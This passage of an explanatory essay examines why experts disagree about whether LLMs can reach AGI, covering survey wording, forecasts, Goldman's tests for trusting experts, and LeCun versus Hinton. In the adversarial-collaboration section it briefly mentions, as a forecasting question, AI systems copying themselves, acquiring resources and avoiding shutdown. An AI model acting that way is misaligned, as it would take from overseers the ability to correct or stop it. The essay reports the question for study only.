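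Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 researchers doubted that scaling up LLMs would achieve AGI. The 76% probably describes a smaller group, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose embodied AI. The published percentages for ethics and safety, such as 49.38% and 71.88%, fit a group of 160 people, or 34% of respondents. If the share who answered the AGI questions was also between 31% and 55%, about 150 to 260 people answered them.

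A sample of 150 limits chance error to about seven percentage points. Self-selection is a bigger problem. If 150 people answered the question and 114 of them were doubtful, those 114 make up only 24% of the 475 people who took the survey. The other 325 may well agree with them, but their views on the question are unknown.

Live Science also replaced "current AI approaches" with LLMs. The original phrase is broader, and respondents had to decide what it covered. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, while the panel was at work. One respondent might have regarded the model's extra reinforcement learning as more scaling, and another as a new approach. Plenty of people who build LLMs would also call success unlikely if "scaling" meant only bigger models and more text. The same answer is much more pessimistic if the term includes everything that machine learning researchers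 already do.

Hassabis expects one or two more breakthroughs and LeCun wants a different foundation, yet both could have given the majority's answer. The 76% is therefore evidence that many researchers doubted current approaches would lead to AGI as they stand. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presented it as showing that they thought the field had chosen the wrong direction, which the result doesn't establish.

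### Newer surveys

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a more recent survey, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of these, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods are sufficient, and 26.2% said that they might be. This does not establish that scepticism has fallen from the earlier survey's 76%, because Cybernews asked a different question, offered a "might be" answer and supplied a definition of AGI, and the margin of error for 103 people is about ten points either way.

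The survey is more useful for comparing respondents' answers to different questions. About 68 of the 103 respondents said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, and about 54 said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 people must have said both. They evidently expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened. So a researcher who says an approach needs a breakthrough may not expect a long wait.

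*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of a much larger group, 4,260 people who had written AI papers. 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. This is compatible with the 76%, since somebody can think that AGI is inevitable but that scaling won't produce it. Those who rejected inevitability were also more likely to name hype as their single greatest worry about AI (10%, compared with 2% of those who accepted it).

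O'Donovan and colleagues criticise surveys that ask for forecasts, because they treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hide the researchers' uncertainty. The complaint is reasonable, but their own question about inevitability has a similar fault. They asked it without giving a definition or a date, so one person who agreed may have expected AGI in three years and another in three hundred.

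### What researchers believe about their colleagues

Most outsiders ask a few researchers what their field thinks instead of running a survey, and the researchers may not know. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tested whether researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, know what their field thinks. They ran a survey in May and June 2022, about six months before the release of ChatGPT. Its target group was people who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, and 327 of them, about 5%, responded.

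Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then estimated how many of their colleagues would. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques with resources that could exist this century would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree, but only 17% did, which was the largest gap in the survey. They chose their predictions from bands 20 percentage points wide, but that could have shifted the average by ten points at most.

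Respondents also underestimated support for the alternatives to pure scaling. Half of them thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 51% thought the same of built-in assumptions designed by experts. They were accurate in predicting how opinion was divided on other disputes. For example, 51% said that a model trained only on text could ever understand language, and the average prediction was 49%.

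Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of the latest large models had given a false picture of researchers' opinions. Researchers learn about each other's views from conferences, colleagues and social media, all of which favour people who are already prominent or provocative. Respondents who were more confident in their predictions were also not more accurate. Those who were completely confident were off by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

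If a journalist had asked ten of these researchers in 2022 what the field thought, all ten might have said that about half of it believed in scaling. Their agreement would have seemed to confirm the estimate, although all ten were making the same mistake. Asking each researcher for their own opinion and counting the answers would have been better. The mistake can also persist because a young researcher who thinks that everybody believes in scaling may avoid publishing doubts, and colleagues then hear fewer of them.

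The 17% figure is not good evidence of current opinion. Americans made up 58% of respondents but about 35% of the members of the field's main society. The statement was also about language problems, not AGI, and it allowed for resources that might appear at any time this century, so it is too early to say whether the 17% were right.

### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts has put the same questions about dates to researchers several times since 2016. In its October 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe, 2,778 researchers took part. Two of the questions concerned machines overtaking people at all kinds of work:

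- In the first, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- In the second, machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The later date for occupations is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

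Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date. The questions also differed in their assumptions, as only the one about tasks included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

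Even for the same event, the estimated dates depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents named the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. AI Impacts had assigned people to the two methods at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

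AI Impacts published an update in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the dates had moved to 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. About 10% of the 19,874 invitations received a response, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find participants. Those researchers have seen the newest systems, but they also have a financial interest in optimism.

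We can learn more from the change between surveys than from any single date, because the wording stayed the same. The date for tasks moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 eight years later. The date for occupations moved later at first, from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey, and then moved earlier.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveys a different panel and reports later dates than the AI Impacts update does for tasks. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. The survey's definition of AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

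| Who answered, and when | Event | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts respondents, October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2098 |
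| Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The last two dates assume that the panel will agree on AGI before 2100, so they are earlier than they would be without that condition. The median expert gave the condition an 80% chance of being met. The experts' answers put half of that 80% before 2050 and three-quarters before 2065, which implies about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065. Without the condition, the 50% date would fall between those two years.

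This is later than the 2042 in the AI Impacts update, even though the Institute's definition leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. The Institute's panellists also answered more than a year later, after much further progress. The two groups had different members and answered different questions, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from each.

The Institute also asked when most panellists would *agree* that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks colleagues will take ten years to admit it, should answer 2050. An earlier question of this type led to a reporting error. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated a statement that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the experts had actually predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest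 description of events. An expert who was certain of that share would not have expected a majority to choose the scenario. The Institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the error.

A median also doesn't show how far apart the experts are. Wladawsky-Berger reports the panel's forecasts of whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. The most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance at 81% and the least optimistic quarter at 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so Alpoge's proof would settle the forecast question if it is correct.

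### The technical points on which experts divide

Different definitions and wordings explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training and the same data, in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists areas where AAAI's panel saw weaknesses in current designs, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. Optimists can accept that most of these weaknesses exist and still expect scaling or modest additions to fix them.

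Experts disagree about whether LLMs generalise or do well only on problems close to their training data. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games should have made the strongest sceptics less sceptical, unless they suspect that OpenAI trained it on similar games. Success at a skill that no developer had reason to prepare for would be stronger evidence of generalisation. Optimists should become more doubtful if several more generations of models improve at coding and mathematics but METR's staff still find none of the evaluations those models design useful.

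On continual learning, experts disagree about whether written notes and long inputs can make up for parameters that stay fixed after training. An employer could test this by giving one unchanged model and several new recruits the same job for six months. If the model's work improved as much as theirs, the claim that AGI needs parameters that keep changing would be hard to defend. If it stopped improving after a week while the recruits kept getting better, notes and long inputs would look like a poor substitute for changing parameters.

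Some researchers think that intelligence needs a body. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers take for granted. It adds that a passive learner typically picks up correlations, whereas one that acts can test what causes what. But the chapter says that a body is "not strictly necessary" for learning about causes. Among the 31% of survey respondents who chose this theme, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but only 20% considered robots, rather than simulated worlds, essential for studying it.

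The NLP survey suggests that the type of training data matters to a sizeable minority. In it, 51% thought that a text-only model could understand language in some sense, and 67% thought that a model that also learned from sources such as images and sensors could. Believers in embodiment should reconsider if a model that has never acted in the physical world could guide a stranger through an unfamiliar repair as well as a mechanic can. Their opponents should reconsider if systems that learned by controlling robots became better than LLMs at work such as designing experiments, after training that cost the same.

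The dispute about world models is partly about what goes on inside an LLM. To show that a model simulates the results of its actions, researchers could look for an internal record of the situation, alter it, and check whether the model's plan changes to match. A system that plans long tasks better than an LLM does with the same computing power could strengthen the case of LeCun's side. That case should weaken if his company's systems can still do little more than move objects around after several well-funded years.

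Some stated disagreements are too vague for any observation to resolve. Of the people who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques. Nobody has a unit for measuring what share of a system's techniques are symbolic, and an LLM that writes proofs in Lean could be classified as above or below 50%.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make people with long timelines revise their assumptions: AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. People with short timelines could make similar commitments, such as agreeing to push their dates back if METR's time horizon is still below a working month at the end of 2028.

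### When opponents work together

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether structured discussion could narrow disagreement about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) by 2100. It recruited 11 experts who were worried about this and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups studied and debated each other's arguments over several weeks, a method psychologists call adversarial collaboration. At the end, the worried group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group had moved much towards the other.

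The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. One was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 points by only one point.

Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people at most intellectual work by 2100, so they weren't mainly arguing about whether AGI is possible. They were much closer about the very long term. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They seem to have disagreed because they had different assumptions about how fast the world changes, how well people adapt, and which side has to prove its case. A few weeks of discussion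 gave them little reason to abandon assumptions they had formed over many years.

The experiment was small and concerned risk, but background assumptions can also sustain disagreement about feasibility. Suppose one researcher gives LLMs a 1% chance of reaching AGI and another gives them 60%. Both then see a result they consider three times as likely if LLMs can reach AGI as if they can't. By the rules of probability, each should triple the odds, which raises the first estimate to about 3% and the second to about 82%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from 59 to 79 percentage points. They would need much more evidence of this kind to reach similar estimates.

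The Institute's newer panel shows how people responded to the same nine months of AI progress. Its members rated the likely importance of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first rating, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

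## How a non-expert can choose between disagreeing experts

Most people who want an opinion on AGI can't assess the technical arguments, so they have to assess the people making them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably trust one of two experts who contradict each other, when he has no opinions of his own to check theirs against. A juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree has a similar problem, but he can at least find out whether each of them was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman looked for comparable checks on intellectual experts and listed five kinds of evidence:

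- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' opinions of their competence, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. Goldman was a little more hopeful, mainly because he thought non-experts could use experts' track records to judge them.

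### LeCun and Hinton

Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton are a hard test for the list because their careers are so similar. LeCun worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s, both persisted with neural networks when few others did, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio. Yet LeCun considers LLMs a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, while Hinton thinks LLMs understand what they say. In 2023 Hinton cut his estimate of the time until AI surpasses people from 30–50 years to 5–20, though he said he had little confidence in the new figure. That forecast doesn't commit him to the view that LLMs will get there unchanged, so his disagreement with LeCun is about how good a foundation LLMs are.

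A novice can follow some of the experts' arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot check it and exoteric if a novice can. Whether a network trained on text forms an internal picture of a physical situation is esoteric. But a novice can see that LeCun's comparison between the internet's text and a child's visual experience can't show that LLMs would fail with any amount of text. Hinton's point that people also make things up is a reply to one argument against understanding in LLMs, but it is not evidence that LLMs understand. The novice can tell that both conclusions need more support, but not which one is right.

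Goldman also suggests watching how a debate goes. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other repeatedly has none, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't judge the answers. Speed and polish are much less reliable signs, because people can be coached to show them. This method requires a long exchange in which each side has to respond to the other, but LeCun and Hinton mostly give their views in interviews and short posts, where either can ignore the other's best point.

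Other experts' opinions don't settle the matter either. Surveys support LeCun's doubts about scaling current methods, but not his claim that it will "never" lead to AGI. Goldman points out that credentials are another form of agreement, because institutions award them to people who have mastered what the institutions' members regard as the field's methods and basic facts. Whether LLMs lead to AGI isn't one of those facts. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, but it was for his work on neural networks in the 1980s, so it is no reason to prefer his opinion of LLMs.

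Experts' interests can strongly affect their conclusions. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. LeCun's company will find it easier to raise money if investors doubt LLMs, but he was already criticising LLMs while he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on them. Hinton was an early investor in Cohere, a company that builds LLMs, though he looks more neutral than LeCun because he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The novice has some reason to discount both men's opinions, but little reason to discount one much more than the other.

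Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence, because claims that only specialists can judge at first can later become checkable by anyone. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such questions right evidently knows something that other people don't.

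LeCun and Hinton have both made famous predictions that turned out badly. In January 2022, LeCun said no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves. In 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. Hinton has since said he meant only reading images, which is part of a radiologist's job.

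These mistakes suggest a little extra caution about LeCun's claims that LLMs can't learn something, and about Hinton's claims that machines will soon replace people. But the two predictions became famous because they were wrong, so they aren't a fair sample of either man's record. The two men also share their greatest success, the bet on neural networks. Goldman's five sources therefore give the novice reasons to be less sure of each man, but no good reason to choose between them.

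### How much agreement counts

A non-expert could ask more experts. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. Hearing that endorsement should then triple the odds that the claim is true. Five such endorsements multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, if they are independent, but if four of the experts are repeating the first, the odds only triple.

Many cases lie in between. Suppose each of the four later experts, knowing what the earlier ones said, has a 90% chance of agreeing if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Each one who agrees multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The table shows how the novice's probability changes for a claim initially considered 10% likely.

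| The five experts | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 243 | 96% |
| Four partly independent of the first | 15 | 63% |
| Four repeat the first | 3 | 25% |

Goldman showed that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. An expert who agrees with a colleague 80% of the time, whether or not the colleague is right, adds no evidence. To add any, he needs evidence of his own, or he has to examine his colleague's reasons carefully enough that he might have caught a mistake. A small group of experts who do either can outweigh a much larger group who do neither.

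Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replied that agreement can count even without this independence, and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's choice of leader can itself be evidence. Suppose a graduate student knows two professors who disagree about LLMs, and decides to believe whatever one of them says. If students choose the correct professor 60% of the time, the student's choice multiplies the odds that his professor is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, even though he never examines the question himself. Goldman could accept this example, since the student is more likely to side with a professor who is right. But it shows that a novice shouldn't ignore followers merely because they are followers.

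Coady gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts, but he also draws on economists' work on information cascades, which shows how a majority can be misleading. Suppose researchers decide one after another whether a method is promising. Each has run a private experiment that gives the right answer two-thirds of the time, and each can see the earlier decisions but not the results behind them. If the first two experiments are favourable, both researchers say yes. A third researcher with an unfavourable result should still say yes, because two favourable results outweigh one unfavourable one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a thousand researchers may agree because of only two experiments. Each of those experiments doubles the odds that the method is promising, so the agreement of all thousand multiplies the odds by only 4, even though every researcher behaved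 sensibly.

AI researchers' opinions are probably only partly independent. They learn the same methods, read the same papers and see the same benchmark results, and many have worked for the same few companies. But LeCun and Hinton came out of the same small research tradition and reached opposite conclusions about LLMs, so shared training evidently doesn't guarantee agreement. If the two of them agreed about something, that would be stronger evidence than one expert's opinion, but weaker than agreement between two experts with nothing in common.

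*Value of independence between experts* also supports variety, because a group with a wider range of critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a false hypothesis. A cognitive scientist and an engineer who trains LLMs will look for different flaws in the same claim, so their agreement is more reassuring than agreement between two engineers. A novice can also ask each expert what convinced them, then count the separate reasons instead of the people. Two laboratories that ran their own scaling experiments on different data provide more evidence than fifty researchers who read about one of those experiments.

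### Whether AGI is a cognitive island

All of this assumes that novices can identify experts. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if people need expertise in it to recognise its experts. This happens when the field has no test that outsiders can interpret and no link to another field that has one. Car repair isn't an island, because any driver can tell whether the car starts. Particle physics isn't one either, even though few people can judge its results, because nuclear engineers depend on it and anybody can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are among the fields most likely to be islands.

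Anyone can ask a chatbot for a program and see whether it runs, so outsiders have good evidence that developers know how to build LLMs. But this doesn't show whether the developers are right about where LLMs will lead. Similarly, airline passengers in 1935 could see that engineers knew how to build propeller planes, but not whether such planes could reach the Moon. The engineers could have answered that question from physics, because a propeller needs air, but nobody has a comparable theory of what AGI needs.

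Outsiders also can't check opinions about AGI through another field, as they can with particle physics. Today's chatbots, chips and data centres would work just as well if LLMs never got any closer to AGI, so their success doesn't depend on anyone being right about AGI. The field seems closest to what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp, a near-island whose tests exist but are hard for outsiders to find and interpret. He gives the example of high finance before the mortgage crash.

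On a true island, people have to choose experts with the same judgement they want the experts to improve. Somebody whose judgement is badly wrong will choose bad experts, who make that judgement worse, even if the person is neither lazy nor dishonest. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. For example, a person who starts out thinking that LLMs merely imitate will find the sceptics perceptive, learn better versions of their arguments and be even more impressed by the next sceptic. An enthusiast can drift the other way. AGI has enough partial tests to slow this down, as long as people look at results that might count against the experts they prefer.

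Nguyen argues that experts can be useful even on an island, because people with some knowledge can recognise others with more. A programmer who uses LLMs every day may not know why they fail on certain tasks. If a researcher can explain the failures she has noticed and correctly describe others she hasn't, she has good reason to think he understands LLMs better than she does, though she can't tell from this whether he is right about AGI.

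### When experts disagree about the test

Experts can get stuck in a similar way. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the "experimenters' regress" in his 1985 book *Changing Order*, using the search for gravitational waves as an example. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that his large aluminium bars had detected these ripples in space. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, but Weber's supporters could answer that those detectors weren't good enough. Physicists couldn't tell which detectors were good without knowing whether there were waves of that strength to detect, and they had built the detectors to find that out.

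Collins found no such problem when he studied physicists trying to build a new kind of laser. They all agreed that a working laser could vaporise concrete, so nobody had to argue about whether a particular one worked.

Tests of general intelligence are more like Weber's detectors. GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 62.7% with another. Someone who is sure that LLMs lack general intelligence can treat the higher score as proof that the test is too easy, and someone who is sure they have it can treat the lower score as proof that its harness was bad. Both use the disputed conclusion to decide which result to trust.

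The philosopher Allan Franklin objected that physicists had good reasons for rejecting Weber's claim. When they fed artificial pulses into the detectors, Weber's data analysis was worse than his critics' at finding them. Researchers can calibrate a test of general intelligence too, by checking that ordinary people pass it and that a program written for one narrow purpose fails. This improves the test, but a sceptic can still say that LLMs pass for different reasons than people do, just as Weber replied that real waves might not resemble the artificial pulses. A machine that did somebody's whole job for years without help would be much closer to the vaporised concrete, because an employer could recognise its success without a theory of intelligence.

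### Everyone is out of bounds

Some experts are easy for a novice to recognise but are experts in the wrong subject. The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, which medical studies did not support. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses him as an example of an expert who judges questions in a field where he lacks the necessary evidence or skills.

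Trespassing is harder to spot when a question belongs to several fields. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized, and gives the example of what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The feasibility of AGI is such a question, and hardly anyone is an expert in all the fields it involves. Machine learning researchers know how systems change as they grow. Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists study how people learn, philosophers study what would count as understanding, and economists study whether a machine that can do a task will replace the person who does it.

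LeCun and Hinton both rely on fields outside their own. LeCun's comparison with a child's visual experience depends on how children learn, and Hinton's defence of LLMs depends on how human memory works. Hinton studied psychology as an undergraduate, so he may be familiar with that subject. His forecast about radiologists went more clearly beyond his expertise, because it required knowledge of what radiologists do besides reading images.

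Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might give:

- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. Engineers who build LLMs often take this view of neuroscience, and they may be right, since they have made a lot of progress without copying the brain. But Ballantyne warns that it is much easier to dismiss another field than to know that it is useless.
- The expert's own evidence is conclusive. This is hard to believe about AGI, because if anybody had conclusive evidence, there would be much less to argue about.
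- The expert's skills transfer. Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment in which schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed its depth. So skills can transfer, but he argues that they often don't transfer between fields, and that people may not notice when they fail to.

*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, objects that it isn't clear who gets to decide who is trespassing. This is a serious problem in the dispute about AGI. A rule that only people who train large models may judge them would exclude nearly all their critics, and a rule that only people who study the mind may say what intelligence is would exclude most of the developers.

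The idea is therefore more useful for sorting an expert's claims than for disqualifying the expert. Ballantyne notes that experts can stay within their own field by making conditional statements. For instance, a machine learning researcher can say that today's LLMs lack human-level intelligence if it requires parameters that keep changing after training. The novice can trust her on that and ask a cognitive scientist whether human-level intelligence does require such parameters.

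### The certainty trough

Confidence is also a poor guide to who knows most. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*, a study of the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles, describes a "certainty trough", a dip in uncertainty among people one step away from the technical work. The specialists who built and tested the systems were well aware of the uncertainties. People who were committed to the missiles but did not produce the data themselves had the fewest doubts. Doubt was high again among people further away, such as supporters of bombers.

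If LLMs follow the same pattern, the researchers who train them will be less certain than the managers, investors and consultants who depend on the results. This would make sense because researchers see the failed training runs and the benchmark scores that changed when somebody altered a setting, while the others mostly see the finished product. LeCun's doubts about LLMs would belong on the far side of the trough, with those of the bomber supporters, because he is committed to a rival technology. That commitment would explain his doubts, but it wouldn't show that they are mistaken.

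MacKenzie's curve was a rough sketch that wasn't based on measurements, and it doesn't fit every field. In 2005 the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen reported that some climate modelers trusted their models too much, and that researchers slightly further from the work could be better at seeing the models' faults. AI also has apparent exceptions, such as Dario Amodei, who helped develop GPT-3 and is now one of the most confident forecasters, though as a chief executive he may be a step away from the daily work. A novice can't assume that insiders will be modest, but can still learn by asking the people who run the experiments what goes wrong, because an admission of weakness is fairly good evidence when it comes from someone who would benefit from hiding it.

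### Asking for predictions that rivals would not make

A novice can learn the most from experts by asking them for dated predictions, especially ones their rivals would reject. If Hinton and LeCun both expect LLMs to get better at mathematics next year, the improvement won't help anyone choose between them. But suppose one expert gives an event an 80% chance by a certain date and his rival gives it 20%. The odds that the first expert's view is right rather than his rival's quadruple if the event happens and fall to a quarter if it doesn't.

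The novice should then check who scored the predictions. Experts who score their own can reinterpret a vague statement after the event or leave out their failures. A reliable scorer needs the exact wording, the date and the rule for deciding the outcome, all published in advance, and must count every prediction in the set. Hinton's forecast would have been much easier to score if he had specified at the time whether he meant reading images or a radiologist's whole job.

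Picking an expert because of an impressive run of successes is also risky, since a few people in any large crowd of commentators will have one by luck. Goldman notes that success is harder to attribute to luck when a question has many possible answers. Predicting the length of task that an AI will be able to complete in two years is therefore a better test than predicting whether AI will improve.

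Few useful predictions have been scored so far, so a novice can divide her confidence among several possibilities instead of picking one, and change the proportions as results come in. Suppose she starts with the probabilities in the second column below. She asks supporters of each view how likely it is that, by the end of 2028, an LLM with fixed parameters will improve at a job over six months as much as a new recruit does. The third column gives their answers, and the last two show what she should believe once the outcome is known.

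| View | Starting probability | Chance of the result if the view is right | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs can reach AGI as they stand | 30% | 80% | 56% | 11% |
| LLMs need one or two further discoveries | 40% | 40% | 37% | 42% |
| AGI needs a different foundation | 30% | 10% | 7% | 47% |

The numbers are invented, and another novice could reasonably start with different ones. But she doesn't need to understand how an LLM works to do the calculation, because the experts supply the third column and an employer can observe the result. If the supporters of a view won't say in advance how likely they think the result is, she shouldn't let them claim it as a success afterwards.

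## How unverifiable claims let through both hype and dismissal

Few experts make dated predictions that their rivals would reject, and they have little reason to. Someone who announces a route to AGI can gain attention, investment or a better job within days, while a decisive test of the claim may be decades away or may never come. Someone who calls the route a dead end also gets attention years before any test. Checking either claim also takes far more work than making it.

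### Why bold claims survive

In 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of progress towards AGI, "I'm basically 70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. No later result could show that the right figure had been 40%, even though the percentage sounds like a measurement. By September he thought AGI had arrived, though AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he gave no definition or test.

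In the same R&D World article, Gary Marcus called LLMs "deeply flawed imitators" and said he had been hearing for a quarter of a century that a little more data would solve the problem next year. His complaint about promoters is fair, but "deeply flawed" is no easier to test than "70 to 80%", because a critic can say it of any system that still makes mistakes.

Hype and dismissal can both spread even when every researcher is honest. Suppose 100 researchers estimate the chance that LLMs will reach AGI, and most answer between 20% and 60%. A conference organiser who wants a lively debate will invite the one who said 1% and the one who said 99%. The audience hears two sincere people and gets a false picture of what the other 98 think.

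Corrections also arrive late and reach fewer people. Posts about the Hierarchical Reasoning Model had millions of views, but finding out why it scored well meant retraining it with one part after another removed. The same thing happened with a sceptical paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*. Many readers took it as proof that LLMs can't reason before anyone pointed out that some of its puzzles were impossible to solve.

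Companies can also influence who checks first. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had seen the model before its launch. This is a reasonable worry about first impressions, though ARC Prize also tested Astra in time for the launch and published its lower score alongside the near-perfect one.

### Being right 95% of the time without knowing anything

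Low odds of success make it even harder to tell who has good judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that people propose 1,000 routes to AGI, of which 50 are sound, and that a reviewer judges each one correctly 60% of the time, whether it is sound or not.

| | Sound routes | Unsound routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | 30 | 380 | 410 |
| Reviewer rejects | 20 | 570 | 590 |

Only 30 of the 410 approved routes are sound, so the reviewer's approval raises a route's chance of being sound from 5% to about 7%. Hype therefore gets through even though the reviewer is honest and does slightly better than guessing. Raising the chance above 50% would take eight reviewers of this quality, all approving the same route and making independent mistakes.

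Suppose someone rejects all 1,000 routes without reading them. He is right 950 times, while the reviewer, who read them all and has some skill, is right only 600 times. Anyone who counts correct verdicts will conclude that he is a better judge than the reviewer.

The man who rejects everything is also useless to anyone who wants to find a sound route, because following him would mean testing nothing and gaining nothing. If each test costs $1 million and a sound route is worth $20 million, testing all 1,000 routes would only break even. Testing the 410 that the reviewer approved would cost $410 million and find routes worth $600 million, for a gain of $190 million.

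Enthusiasts can earn an undeserved reputation in the same way when the odds favour them. Scores on AI benchmarks have risen almost every year, so a commentator who always predicts a higher score will usually be right. It helps to compare a sceptic's or an enthusiast's record with that of someone who always gives the same answer. Sceptics show skill by identifying the few approaches that work, and enthusiasts by identifying the ones that don't.

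Nobody knows what share of approaches are feasible, and it may be far from 5%. If it were 30%, an expert who rejected every approach would be right only 70% of the time. The dismissive expert's reputation therefore depends partly on a share that nobody can measure until some approach has succeeded.

### Three announcements and what outsiders could check

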